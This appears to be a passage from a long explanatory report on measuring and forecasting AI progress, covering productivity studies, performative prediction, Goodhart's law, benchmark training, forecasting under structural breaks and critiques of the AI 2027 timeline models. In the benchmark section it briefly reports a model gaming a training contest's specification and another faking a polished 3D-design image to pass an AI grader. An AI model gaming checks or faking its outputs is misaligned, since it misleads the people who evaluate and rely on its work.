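The gap widens as AI gets better. If a code change used to take five hours and now takes one, the gain is 67% on the old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on the new tasks. METR shows that the gain in value lies between the other two whenever people divide their time sensibly and know how much AI helps with each task. A survey or work log that covers only what people do now therefore tends to exaggerate AI's value. Partly for this reason, METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) treats its estimates of time saved as a soft upper bound on the real gain. It also notes that running more agents at once may raise the estimated saving.

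Records from whole firms can show whether extra code turns into finished software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times or not at all. Coding agents increased the number of code changes submitted for review by 23%. The number of completed issues (units of planned work) did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. Reviewers had become a bottleneck. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, where coding activity rose by up to 180% but software releases rose by only 30%.

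These studies don't require anyone to give up AI, but they do rely on an assumption. Chen and Stratton assume that early adopters, late adopters and non-adopters would have followed similar paths without the tools. If firms adopt agents just as they start to grow, the method counts some of that growth as an effect of the agents.

### Predictions that change their outcomes

METR's employees reported smaller gains from AI than any other group in the survey. METR suspects that they lowered their estimates because they knew about the earlier published trial, in which people overrated AI's help.

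*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict. In one of its examples, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Let $\theta$ stand for the settings of the bank's prediction model. The data then come from a distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ that depends on the model in use, rather than from a fixed distribution $\mathcal{D}$ as in ordinary machine learning.

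A simple case shows what happens when a forecaster keeps updating on new data. Suppose someone publishes a forecast $p$ of next year's spending on data centres, and investors react to it, so that average spending is $m + e\,p$. The number $e$ is the strength of the reaction. A forecaster who ignores the reaction uses each year's average outcome as the next forecast:

$$p_{t+1} = m + e\,p_t.$$

A forecast that comes true on average must satisfy $p = m + e\,p$, which gives

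$$p^* = \frac{m}{1-e}.$$

Subtracting this from the updating rule gives $p_{t+1} - p^* = e\,(p_t - p^*)$. The gap between the forecast and $p^*$ is multiplied by $e$ every year, so it shrinks toward zero only when $e$ is between −1 and 1. If $m$ and the first forecast are both $60 billion, the forecasts develop as follows.

| Reaction $e$ | Successive forecasts, in billions of dollars | What happens |
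|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60, 90, 105, 112.5 | They settle at 120 |
| −0.5 | 60, 30, 45, 37.5 | They settle at 40 |
| −1 | 60, 0, 60, 0 | They alternate forever |
| 1.2 | 60, 132, 218, 322 | They grow without limit |

In the third row, a forecast of 30 would come true, but repeated updating never reaches it. A forecaster who knew how people react to the forecast could publish 30 immediately. Without that knowledge, the forecaster would see swings that look like a change in the outside world.

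Perdomo and colleagues proved a more general condition. Let $\varepsilon$ be the most that the distribution of data can move when the model's settings move by one unit. Let $\beta$ be the fastest rate at which the slope of the loss, the penalty for errors, can change as the settings or the data change. Let $\gamma$ be the least amount by which the loss curves upwards as the settings change. Retraining settles at a single point whenever

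$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

For squared error in the spending example, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 2 and $\varepsilon$ is the size of $e$, so the condition is the same as before. If the reaction is stronger or the loss lacks the right shape, retraining can fail to settle. An abrupt reaction may leave no stable forecast. Suppose engineers repair a dam if the forecast probability of failure is at least 50%, and the dam fails if they don't. The dam then fails whenever the forecast is below 50% and holds otherwise, so a forecaster who always predicts a repeat of the last outcome alternates between 0% and 100%.

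### Stable predictions and best predictions

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces would give the same model again. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest expected loss once the world has reacted to it:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(Z;\theta), \qquad \theta_{\text{best}} = \arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

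Here $Z$ is an observation and $\ell$ is the loss. The definition of stability compares alternatives in the world that the stable model created, while the other definition evaluates each alternative in the world it would create. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains that the data a stable prediction produces can't refute that prediction.

In the spending example, the stable forecast and the forecast with the lowest expected error are the same if the forecast doesn't affect how widely spending varies around its average. They can differ if a forecast can make the outcome easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a biased coin. With illustrative numbers, the chance of heads is 60%, plus 0.3 percentage points for every point by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 64.3% is stable, because the coin then comes up heads 64.3% of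 the time. But a forecast of 75% has a lower expected squared error, 0.225 instead of 0.230. It overstates the chance of heads, which is then only 67.5%, but it makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict.

A stable prediction is close to the best one when the reaction to it is weak and the loss is well behaved, and Perdomo and colleagues bound the distance between the two. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) reports that retraining can converge to the worst available choice when reactions are stronger.

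"Best" here means most accurate, which may not be good for anyone. A bank that predicted every borrower would default, and charged interest so high that none could repay, would make perfect predictions. The theory also assumes that the world's response to a model stays fixed, so that the same model always produces the same distribution of data. If investors learn to ignore a forecaster who has misled them, $e$ changes and the earlier calculation no longer applies.

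### The Lucas critique and Goodhart's law

The economist Robert Lucas made a related argument in 1976 about the models governments used to choose policies. Economists estimated these models from past data, but people's past choices depended on the policies they expected. A new policy changes people's choices, so the relationships in the model may change too. For example, in past data, unemployment was lower when inflation was high. If a government creates inflation on purpose, workers and firms come to expect it and build it into wages, and the gain in employment disappears.

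Goodhart's law comes from Charles Goodhart's 1975 work on British monetary policy. He observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when authorities try to use them for control. People now mostly use the law more broadly to mean that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target.

The Lucas critique is about how people respond to their circumstances. That response can change when the rules change, even if every statistic stays accurate and nobody tries to influence one. Goodhart's law is instead about the link between a measure and what it stands for. That link weakens because someone is trying to move the measure.

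The spending example can illustrate both the Lucas critique and Goodhart's law. The Lucas critique applies if a new tax changes how strongly investors respond to forecasts, because a value of $e$ estimated before the tax then gives wrong predictions after it. If the government pays companies according to the spending they report, they may relabel other costs as data-centre spending, and the total then rises without more building, as Goodhart's law describes. The two overlap when the new rule itself rewards a high score.

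In performative prediction, publishing a forecast is enough to change real spending, even if nobody treats it as a target. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) therefore warns against equating the field with Goodhart's law.

### Training for benchmarks

Customers and investors compare benchmark scores, so AI developers have good reason to raise theirs. They can do this by training on tasks similar to those in the test and rewarding answers that pass an automatic check, even without leaked test questions.

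The Lucas critique and Goodhart's law both apply to benchmark results. Suppose an analyst uses models from 2023 to estimate how much useful work a model can do at each benchmark score. If developers later shift training towards tasks that a program can check, a model with the same score may do less useful work in 2026. This is the Lucas critique, and it applies even if every model earned its score by doing the tasks as intended. Under Goodhart's law, we should also expect some models to find ways to pass the check without doing the task.

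*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Claude Fable set a record in a contest to train an image classifier as quickly as possible. It did so with a substantive idea, training on smaller images first, but it also gamed the contest's specification. In another test, two models improved on a starting program by about 23%, mostly by shortening a training schedule that was longer than necessary. That improvement is real, but it would not have been available if the starting program had been well tuned.

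An automatic check can also stop working when models change. For the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, researchers built an AI judge of freelance work and tuned it on four earlier models until it accepted the same share of their work as people did, 3.3%. It then accepted far too much work from two newer models. One newer model, GPT-5.5, had used an image generator to fake a good-looking picture of a 3D design. Developers are unlikely to have trained against this judge, since the researchers built it themselves. But training models to please graders in general could have the same effect, and so could poor work simply looking more polished.

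High scores also don't guarantee good results on ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, not even the two models at the top of its capability index. This is weak evidence that training for benchmarks caused the shortfall, since the work may be harder than the benchmarks.

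Training for a benchmark can also produce real ability. A student who practises for a mathematics exam usually learns some mathematics, and a model trained to make hidden tests pass may become better at fixing bugs. Goodhart's law matters little when the check is nearly the same as the goal. A program that gives the same results in half the time is better, whatever the developer's motive for training the model that wrote it.

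Abilities can also improve on tasks that developers did not target. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 had become quite reliable at several robot-programming tasks. It reports that it had made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics, and attributes the progress to general scaling. This is a company's account of its own training, and it doesn't show that practice on benchmarks caused the improvement.

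An evaluator can estimate how much of a gain is general by writing a new test of the same skill and giving it to the old and new models. If the new model gains 30 points on the public benchmark and 20 on an equally difficult new test, about two thirds of the gain carried over. To learn whether the gain extends to work that a program can't check, the evaluator needs people to judge that work without knowing which model produced it. The two-thirds figure applies only to those two models, because the next one may come from a different mix of training. The evaluator also needs a new test each time, since developers can train for the last one as soon as they know what it measures.

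## Forecasting methods that allow for change

Developers keep changing how they train AI models, so last year's results may be a poor guide to next year's. Old results still help a forecaster, because averaging more results reduces chance error. Forecasting methods that allow for change differ mainly in how much weight they give older results.

### How much of the past to use

Suppose a quantity rises by $d$ every period, and each observation of it includes random noise with variance $s^2$. A forecaster who doesn't know about the rise predicts the next value by averaging the last $w$ observations. Averaging reduces the variance of the noise to $s^2/w$. But the observations are on average about $w/2$ periods old, so the forecast is too low by about $dw/2$. Leaving aside the noise in the next observation itself, the expected squared error is roughly

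$$E(w) \approx \frac{s^2}{w} + \left(\frac{dw}{2}\right)^2.$$

A longer window shrinks the noise term and enlarges the lag term. The error is smallest where the derivative is zero:

$$-\frac{s^2}{w^2} + \frac{d^2 w}{2} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w = \left(\frac{2s^2}{d^2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

If $s$ is 10 and $d$ is 0.5, the best window is the cube root of 800, or about 9.

| Observations averaged | Error from noise | Error from lag | Total |
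|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 3 | 33 | 0.6 | 34 |
| 9 | 11 | 5 | 16 |
| 20 | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| 40 | 2.5 | 100 | 102.5 |

The drift in this example is only a twentieth of the typical noise, too small to notice from one observation to the next. Yet averaging 40 observations is slightly worse than using the latest one alone. Any window length from 6 to 13 observations gives an error within 20% of the minimum, so the exact choice within that range matters little.

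A forecaster who notices the rise can remove the lag by fitting a sloping line. But if the slope later changes, the outdated slope will bias the forecast, just as an outdated level does.

### Old data after a break

When the level jumps instead of drifting, discarding everything from before the jump can make forecasts worse, as Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) showed in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*. With the same noise and four observations since a jump of 5 units, the average of those four has an expected squared error of 25. Adding four observations from before the jump cuts the noise term to 12.5 and introduces a bias of 2.5 units, which adds 6.25, so the total falls to 18.75. If the jump was 20 units, adding even one older observation raises the error from 25 to 36.

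Old data are therefore most useful when the break was small and few observations have come in since. They are also more useful if the data became noisier after the break, because the older observations are then more precise.

In practice, a forecaster has to estimate when the break happened and how large it was. Pesaran and Timmermann ran 5,000 simulations of each of several kinds of break, in series of 100 or 200 observations. A standard test often misjudged the date. For one small break after observation 25, the average estimate was 16, and for large breaks after observation 75, it was 62. A method that used such estimates to calculate the ideal amount of old data to keep generally did slightly worse than discarding all of it.

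No method was best in every case. After large breaks, estimating the date of the break helped. After one kind of small break, averaging the forecasts from many windows without estimating the date worked best. When there was no break, using all the data was best, but the methods that allowed for a break at any date were only 2% or 3% less accurate, so they are worth using if a break is at all likely.

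Another option is to test several window lengths on the most recent data and keep the one that would have predicted it best. Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves tested the curve's shape in a similar way, but not the window's length. It ranked the curves mainly on forecasts six months ahead, so the winner may not be the best for forecasts a year ahead.

### Ways to update a forecast

In the table, $y_t$ is the latest observation and $m_t$ is the resulting forecast of the next one.

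| Method | Update rule | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling window | $m_t = m_{t-1} + (y_t - y_{t-w})/w$ | Takes $w$ observations to absorb a jump |
| Exponential discounting | $m_t = m_{t-1} + \lambda\,(y_t - m_{t-1})$ | Stays behind a steady trend |
| Level correction | Add the model's latest error to its next forecasts | Carries one observation's noise into every forecast |
| Changing parameters | $m_t = m_{t-1} + K_t\,(y_t - m_{t-1})$, with $K_t$ recalculated each time | Spreads a sudden jump over many periods |
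| Regime switching | Update the probability of each regime, then weight the regimes' forecasts | Has no regime for conditions that are new |
| Forecast averaging | $m_t$ is the mean of several forecasts | Keeps any error that all the forecasts share |

A rolling window gives full weight to an observation until it drops out, so an odd value moves the forecast when it enters the window and again when it leaves. Exponential discounting avoids this by reducing an observation's weight gradually, to $\lambda(1-\lambda)^k$ after $k$ periods. With $\lambda$ at 0.2, the weighted average age of the observations is the same as in a nine-period window. After a jump in the series, the forecast closes a fifth of the remaining gap each period, leaving about a third after five periods and a tenth after ten.

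Models with changing parameters treat the level, or the slope, as something that moves by a small random amount every period. For a level, the standard algorithm, called the Kalman filter, sets

$$K_t = \frac{P_t}{P_t + s^2},$$

where $P_t$ measures how uncertain the forecaster is about the current level. The forecast moves a lot when the level is poorly known and little when observations are noisy. If the level always moves by similar amounts, $K_t$ settles at a constant and the method becomes exponential discounting. For example, it settles at 0.2 if the variance of the level's movements is 5% of the variance of the noise. The same approach can track a trend's slope, but with only 17 record-setting AI models to learn from, a slope that is free to move will mostly follow the noise.

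A regime-switching model assumes that the world alternates between a few states, such as slow and fast progress. Let $\pi_t$ be the probability of the fast state before the latest result. If $f_1$ and $f_0$ are the probabilities of that result in the fast and slow states, the updated probability is

$$p_t = \frac{\pi_t f_1}{\pi_t f_1 + (1-\pi_t) f_0}.$$

A forecaster who gives a 10% chance that AI progress is in a fast state, then sees a result four times as likely in that state as in the slow one, raises the chance to 31%. A model that updates this way adapts quickly if the states recur, as recessions do. AI progress has changed pace perhaps once or twice since 2020, which is too few times to estimate how long a fast period usually lasts.

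Averaging works because the errors of different forecasts partly cancel. It protects against choosing the worst window, though it also means never using the best one alone. After a large break, the forecasts from long windows are all wrong in the same direction, so including them in the average slows the adjustment.

### Shifts in level

Economists have studied level correction closely because their models have often failed after sudden changes. Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, argue that unexpected shifts in level are the main cause of such failures. After a shift in level, a model's forecasts can be wrong in the same direction every time, whereas other changes, such as a variable responding more weakly to its own past, can leave the average forecast error at zero.

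Models that predict a return to normal are especially vulnerable to changes in what is normal. In one example, a quantity moves halfway back to its normal level each period. That level rises from 100 to 120, but the model still uses 100. For comparison, a naive rule predicts that the last change will repeat.

| Periods after the shift | Actual value | Model's forecast | Naive forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
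| 1 | 110 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 115 | 105 | 120 |
| 3 | 117.5 | 107.5 | 120 |
| 4 | 118.8 | 108.8 | 120 |

The model's forecasts stay 10 units too low. The naive rule is just as wrong in the first period, but its error halves every period after that. It needs no theory of what happened, because the last change already includes the effects of the shift and of any variables the forecaster left out. In real data the last change also includes noise, and copying it doubles the noise's contribution to the error variance. Clements and Hendry concede that the rule "closely tracks outcomes after the event" and doesn't really forecast.

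Level correction keeps the model but adds its latest error to each new forecast. *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change* (Clements and Hendry, 1996) proved that this removes the bias at every horizon if the model's constant term changed once, before the forecast. However, it at least doubles the variance of the forecast error.

They fitted a model of British wages, prices and unemployment to data up to 1979, then tested the correction on the model's forecasts for the period to early 1993. The long-run relationship among the three seems to have changed in the 1980s. The table gives the errors for hourly earnings, with the overall error calculated from the published averages and spreads.

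| Forecasting method | Average overestimate, 3 years ahead | Spread of errors, 3 years ahead | Overall error, 3 years ahead | Overall error, 1 year ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without correction | 8.9% | 3.7% | 9.6% | 5.2% |
| Add the latest error | 3.2% | 12.2% | 12.6% | 4.5% |
| Add the average of the last four errors | 4.1% | 8.0% | 9.0% | 3.2% |
| Simpler model of growth rates only | 7.0% | 2.8% | 7.5% | 3.2% |

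Correcting by the latest error removed most of the bias three years ahead but made the forecasts worse overall. Correcting by the average of four errors worked better and cut the one-year error by almost 40%. The simpler model, which has no normal level to return to, did at least as well at three years without any correction, although it describes the data before 1980 less accurately.

All of these methods adjust to a shift only after it appears in the data. If the shift comes after the forecast is made, they do no better than the methods they replace.

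### Intervals that learn from their misses

A forecaster can also respond to change by widening the range around a forecast. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, give a simple rule for this. Suppose the forecaster wants 90% of the ranges to contain the outcome, so the target miss rate $\alpha$ is 0.1. Each range is just wide enough to have covered a share $1-\alpha_t$ of past errors. After each outcome, the forecaster updates the setting:

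$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit. With the step size $\gamma$ at 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045 and makes the next range wider. A hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits undo one miss. A larger step adapts faster, but it also makes the width swing about when nothing has changed.

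The rule comes with a guarantee that holds however the data behave, even if someone picks them to defeat it:

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

With these settings and a starting value of 0.1, the right-hand side is $181/T$. After 10,000 forecasts, the share of misses must be between 8.2% and 11.8%.

This guarantee applies to the average, not to any single forecast. The misses could all come in the same crisis, when the forecasts matter most. The ranges could also be useless. If $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, the rule gives an infinitely wide range, which can't miss. If $\alpha_t$ rises above one, the rule gives an empty range, which always misses. A forecaster who gave infinite ranges nine times out of ten and empty ones the rest of the time would have exactly 90% coverage.

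In practice the method can work much better than that. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the daily volatility of 12 stocks, with a model they kept refitting to about the last five years of prices. Coverage over two-year stretches stayed close to 90%, varying about as much as it would by chance alone. With a fixed $\alpha$, coverage fell well below 90% on several stocks, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, even though the model was refitted in the same way.

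Daily prices supply thousands of outcomes, but 20 yearly forecasts about AI give a bound of 905 percentage points, which is too large to rule anything out.

### A limit on every strategy

Some loss from change is unavoidable, and learning theorists have calculated how much in a standard problem called the multi-armed bandit. In each of $T$ rounds, a gambler plays one of $K$ slot machines and sees only that machine's payout. The gambler's regret is how much less they win, on average, than someone who always knows which machine is currently best.

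Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, let the machines' average payouts change. They measure the total change, $V$, by adding up the largest movement of any machine's average from each round to the next. For any strategy, there is a pattern of changes within that total for which

$$\text{regret} \ge C\,(KV)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3},$$

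where $C$ is a fixed constant. For a given number of machines, the unavoidable loss therefore grows as $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. When nothing changes, good strategies keep the loss to the order of $\sqrt{T}$.

If the total amount of change is limited, the gambler's average loss per round still shrinks with time, but more slowly than in a fixed world. The total loss grows with $\sqrt{T}$ in a fixed world and with $T^{2/3}$ in a changing one. Over a million rounds, these are 1,000 and 10,000. Eight times as much change doubles the total loss. If the machines keep changing at a steady rate, $V$ and the total loss both grow in proportion to $T$, so the average loss per round does not shrink.

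The proof divides time into batches, and in each batch one machine chosen at random pays slightly more than the others. The advantage is so small that the batch ends at about the time the gambler could have found the better machine, and what the gambler has learned does not help in the next batch. This is a worst case. Earlier work showed that if the best machine changes only a few times, strategies can get back to the order of $\sqrt{T}$.

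Forecasters usually see the outcome whatever they predicted, so the bandit result doesn't apply to them directly. But a moving average under steady drift gives the same exponents. With the best window, its typical error is proportional to $d^{1/3}$. If the level drifts by $V$ in total over $T$ periods, the drift per period is $d = V/T$, and the total error is proportional to $T(V/T)^{1/3} = V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. A forecaster who uses a simple average can't avoid this loss, even if they know the drift and choose the best window.

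### Three windows for the time horizon

METR's three doubling times for AI time horizons lead to very different forecasts. In January 2026, METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out in late November, at 320 minutes. With a doubling time of $D$ days, the horizon after twelve months is

$$320 \times 2^{365/D} \text{ minutes}.$$

| Data used | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon after twelve months | Range from the uncertain starting value |
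|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours | 10–44 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours | 20–84 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 92 hours | 49–208 hours |

The last column uses the 95% interval for the starting value, 170 to 729 minutes, and treats the doubling time as exact. After one year, the choice of window changes the forecast by a factor of almost five, slightly more than the uncertainty in the starting value does. After two years, the choice of window would change it by a factor of 22, while the effect of the starting value would stay the same.

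Errors in the human times for METR's tasks mostly affect the estimated time horizons rather than their doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* without treating the human times as exact, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times are systematically too long or too short, and counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, because the recorded times for those tasks would then be too short.

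There was also a reason to expect slower growth. The trend since 2023 starts with GPT-4, in the 2-to-30-minute range, where Fithian found that difficulty barely rises, so the early doublings may have been easier to achieve than later ones.

All three forecasts apply only to tasks like METR's, which are mostly in software. METR (2026) reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight. If that ratio stayed the same, 37 hours of software work would correspond to between 22 and 56 minutes of visual computer use.

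According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), METR updated its measurements almost exactly a year after Opus 4.5 came out. It found that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or 40 hours, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Of the three forecasts, the one from the 2023 window was closest to 40 hours. The geometric mean of the three, which averages them in doublings, was almost exactly 40 hours. One result isn't enough to show that averaging is the better method, particularly since Kinniment and colleagues changed the tasks for this update and "about a week" is a round figure.

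### How recent AI forecasts have done

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra made a median forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year, which was more cautious than the 2023 window. Cotra gave a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. Seven weeks later, on 5 March, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that the forecast already felt "much too conservative" and revised it to over 100 hours.

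If models had reached about 40 hours by November, the January median was too low, but the result is near the edge of the range Cotra gave. A well-calibrated forecaster should see outcomes above the 80th percentile one time in five. The March revision looks too high, since going from 40 hours to 100 by the end of December would take more than one doubling in about six weeks. The revision relied partly on a single noisy measurement, which is a weakness of adjusting a forecast's level by its latest error. It was also a guess at the horizon METR would find if it had enough long tasks.

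Cotra's forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index was also too low. The top score in January was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so Cotra predicted 169 for the end of 2026. The record stood at 174 in November, although Epoch AI changed its statistical method that month. This result is only partly independent evidence of fast progress in 2026, because the same models set the records on both measures.

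Another forecast from early 2026 was that growth in time horizons would slow again. They had been growing about tenfold a year since 2024, compared with about threefold before. The forecaster argued that companies had sped up growth by expanding reinforcement learning from a small share of their training compute to a large one, which they can do only once. Growth would therefore begin to slow in 2026, and time horizons would go back to doubling every seven months in 2027. The forecaster allowed that progress might speed up instead if AI began to help with AI research.

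By November there was no sign of a slowdown. The reported doubling time was 3.6 months, about the same as in early 2026. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR's assessment of Anthropic also found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress there from accelerating further.

The prediction could still come true, because a recent slowdown would be hard to detect. If the doubling time had gone from 3.5 months to 7 at the end of May, the old trend would have implied a horizon 1.8 times as long by the end of November. That difference is within METR's usual error bars of about a factor of two in each direction. Errors are somewhat smaller when comparing one model with another, but detecting the slowdown would probably still take until well into 2027.

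Cotra's forecasts for 2025 had gone wrong in a different way. In a December 2024 survey by the forecasting group Sage, which scored the answers a year later, Cotra overestimated the scores on almost every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where the best result jumped from about 2% to 24% roughly a week after the forecast. Cotra also underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, predicting $17 billion when it reached $30.5 billion. Part of that miss may come from the starting figure, which Sage gave as about $4.5 billion but which may have been $6.4 billion. Starting from the higher figure, the growth rate Cotra predicted would have led to about $24 billion.

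These scores show the danger of correcting too quickly, although they cover only one participant and not the whole panel. After 2025, a forecaster in Cotra's position could reasonably have lowered all benchmark forecasts for 2026, which would have made them less accurate.

Forecasts of more distant events can't be scored yet, but large revisions are a sign of how uncertain they are. The AI Futures Project forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months, and a colleague's moved by a similar amount. The medians moved partly because of results from new models and partly because the forecasters had switched to METR's new task suite, which changed the measurements of old models.

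## Simple trend lines and detailed models of AI progress

A straight line fitted to the logarithms of METR's time horizons has two parameters, a level and a slope. A forecaster who extends it will find out within months if it was badly wrong. However, the line has no term for computing power, research staff or policy, so a forecaster who expects one of these to change can only guess at a new slope. A causal model makes progress depend on such inputs, as Whitfill and colleagues' small model of a compute slowdown does. But each added cause needs at least one more parameter, and there are few results from which to estimate it.

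Forecasters therefore trade off realism against tractability, which is how easily people can understand, fit and check a model. The AI Futures Project has moved a long way towards realism, and its models have the drawbacks as well as the benefits.

### One extra parameter in the AI 2027 model

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might become superintelligent in 2027. An accompanying model forecast when a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply, would arrive. In the simpler of the model's two versions, the 80% time horizon starts at 15 minutes in 2025 and grows until it reaches a threshold, which one forecaster put at 1.5 months and another at ten years.

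Both forecasters gave a probability of about 40% to ordinary exponential growth and about 40% to "superexponential" growth, in which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes $T_0$ and each later one is shorter by a share $\alpha$, then $n$ doublings take

$$T_0 + T_0(1-\alpha) + \dots + T_0(1-\alpha)^{n-1} = T_0\,\frac{1-(1-\alpha)^n}{\alpha}.$$

This total stays below $T_0/\alpha$ for every $n$. With the forecasters' central values of 4.5 months and 10%, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous physicist titotal, points out how strange this is. The table uses the same central values, assumes 2,000 working hours a year, and leaves out the model's speedup from AI's help with research.

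| Starting horizon | Threshold | Time needed if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Time needed if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 206 months | 44.6 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 234 months | 44.8 months |

Lowering the starting point by a factor of 60 billion, to 15 nanoseconds, delays arrival by more than 13 years if the doubling time is constant, but by only 8 to 15 months on the schedule with shrinking doubling times. When a Reddit user ran the project's code with the lower start, the most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

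The forecasters justified the curve by arguing that AI systems will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so the horizon should at some point become infinite (AI Futures Project, *AI Futures Model*, 2025). But they had conceded in their original write-up that METR scores absolute success, so even an AI better than any person might have a finite horizon. They could also say that the formula is an approximation that has to hold only until the horizon reaches the threshold. titotal accepts that as a possible defence but wants evidence for this particular approximation, and there was little. METR's first study had 11 data points, and titotal fitted two three-parameter curves that both matched them closely. One gives an infinite horizon by 2030, and the other gives a horizon of a few months.

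*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* objects that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data. This objection may be fair for some of the graphs, but the 45-month limit follows from the formula alone.

Lifland, one of the forecasters, agreed to drop one of the arguments for the curve, and a later version of the model treats $\alpha$ as uncertain. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the whole model and reported its own errors. With median parameters and superexponential growth, the old model had put the superhuman coder in January 2027. The new one put it in December 2031. About two of the five years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. The old model's developers had inadvertently assumed that software improvements never get harder to find, and a bug had exaggerated the help from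 intermediate AI systems. Slower projected growth in compute and staff, the limits that experiment compute places on research, and revised parameters each account for about another year.

These corrections changed the project's forecasts more than all the new evidence since April had. Such a mistake would be easy to see in a two-parameter line. But because the project's code was public, outsiders could change one assumption at a time. *The practical value of flawed models*, for example, describes setting the probability of superexponential growth to about zero.

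### The AI Futures Model, step by step

The replacement, called the AI Futures Model, works as a loop.

1. The forecaster supplies projections of the leading company's computing power and research staff. Growth in either can slow, for instance because chips or energy run short.
2. Training compute and software efficiency combine into effective compute, which stands for capability, as in Cotra's calculation.
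3. As effective compute rises, AI takes over more coding tasks. The milestone here is the Automated Coder, which can replace a company's entire coding staff. In the original version, forecasters guessed how long a time horizon this requires and used METR's trend to work out the matching effective compute.
4. AI also gets better at "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Once its taste matches the best human researcher's, it counts as a Superhuman AI Researcher, and the company no longer needs human researchers.
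5. Coding labour, research taste and compute for experiments together determine how fast software efficiency grows. The higher efficiency then goes back into step 2.

The program runs the loop many times with different parameter values. Its output is a range of dates for each milestone, up to superintelligence.

The loop speeds up if research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. It slows down in the median case. If better taste were the only source of progress, each doubling of AI's boost to research would take 20% longer than the last, and ten doublings would take 26 times as long as the first. In 38% of simulations, the doublings get shorter. If each took 30% less time than the last, as in the AI 2027 model, ten doublings would take 3.2 times as long as the first. Only some of the parameter values are based on data, and the project describes the others as intuitive guesses.

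### How the forecasts moved in 2026

In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. Results from new models and METR's new task suite were part of the reason. The AI Futures Project lists two further changes to the inputs:

- The forecasters shortened the current doubling time of the horizon from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland).
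- Kokotajlo lowered the 80% time horizon that an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, having been impressed by Opus 4.6.

As a rough estimate, if about ten doublings remained, saving 1.5 months on each would bring the date forward by 15 months. Cutting the requirement to a third would remove 1.6 doublings, or about six months. So the shift of roughly a year and a half came partly from measurements and partly from a changed opinion about what they mean.

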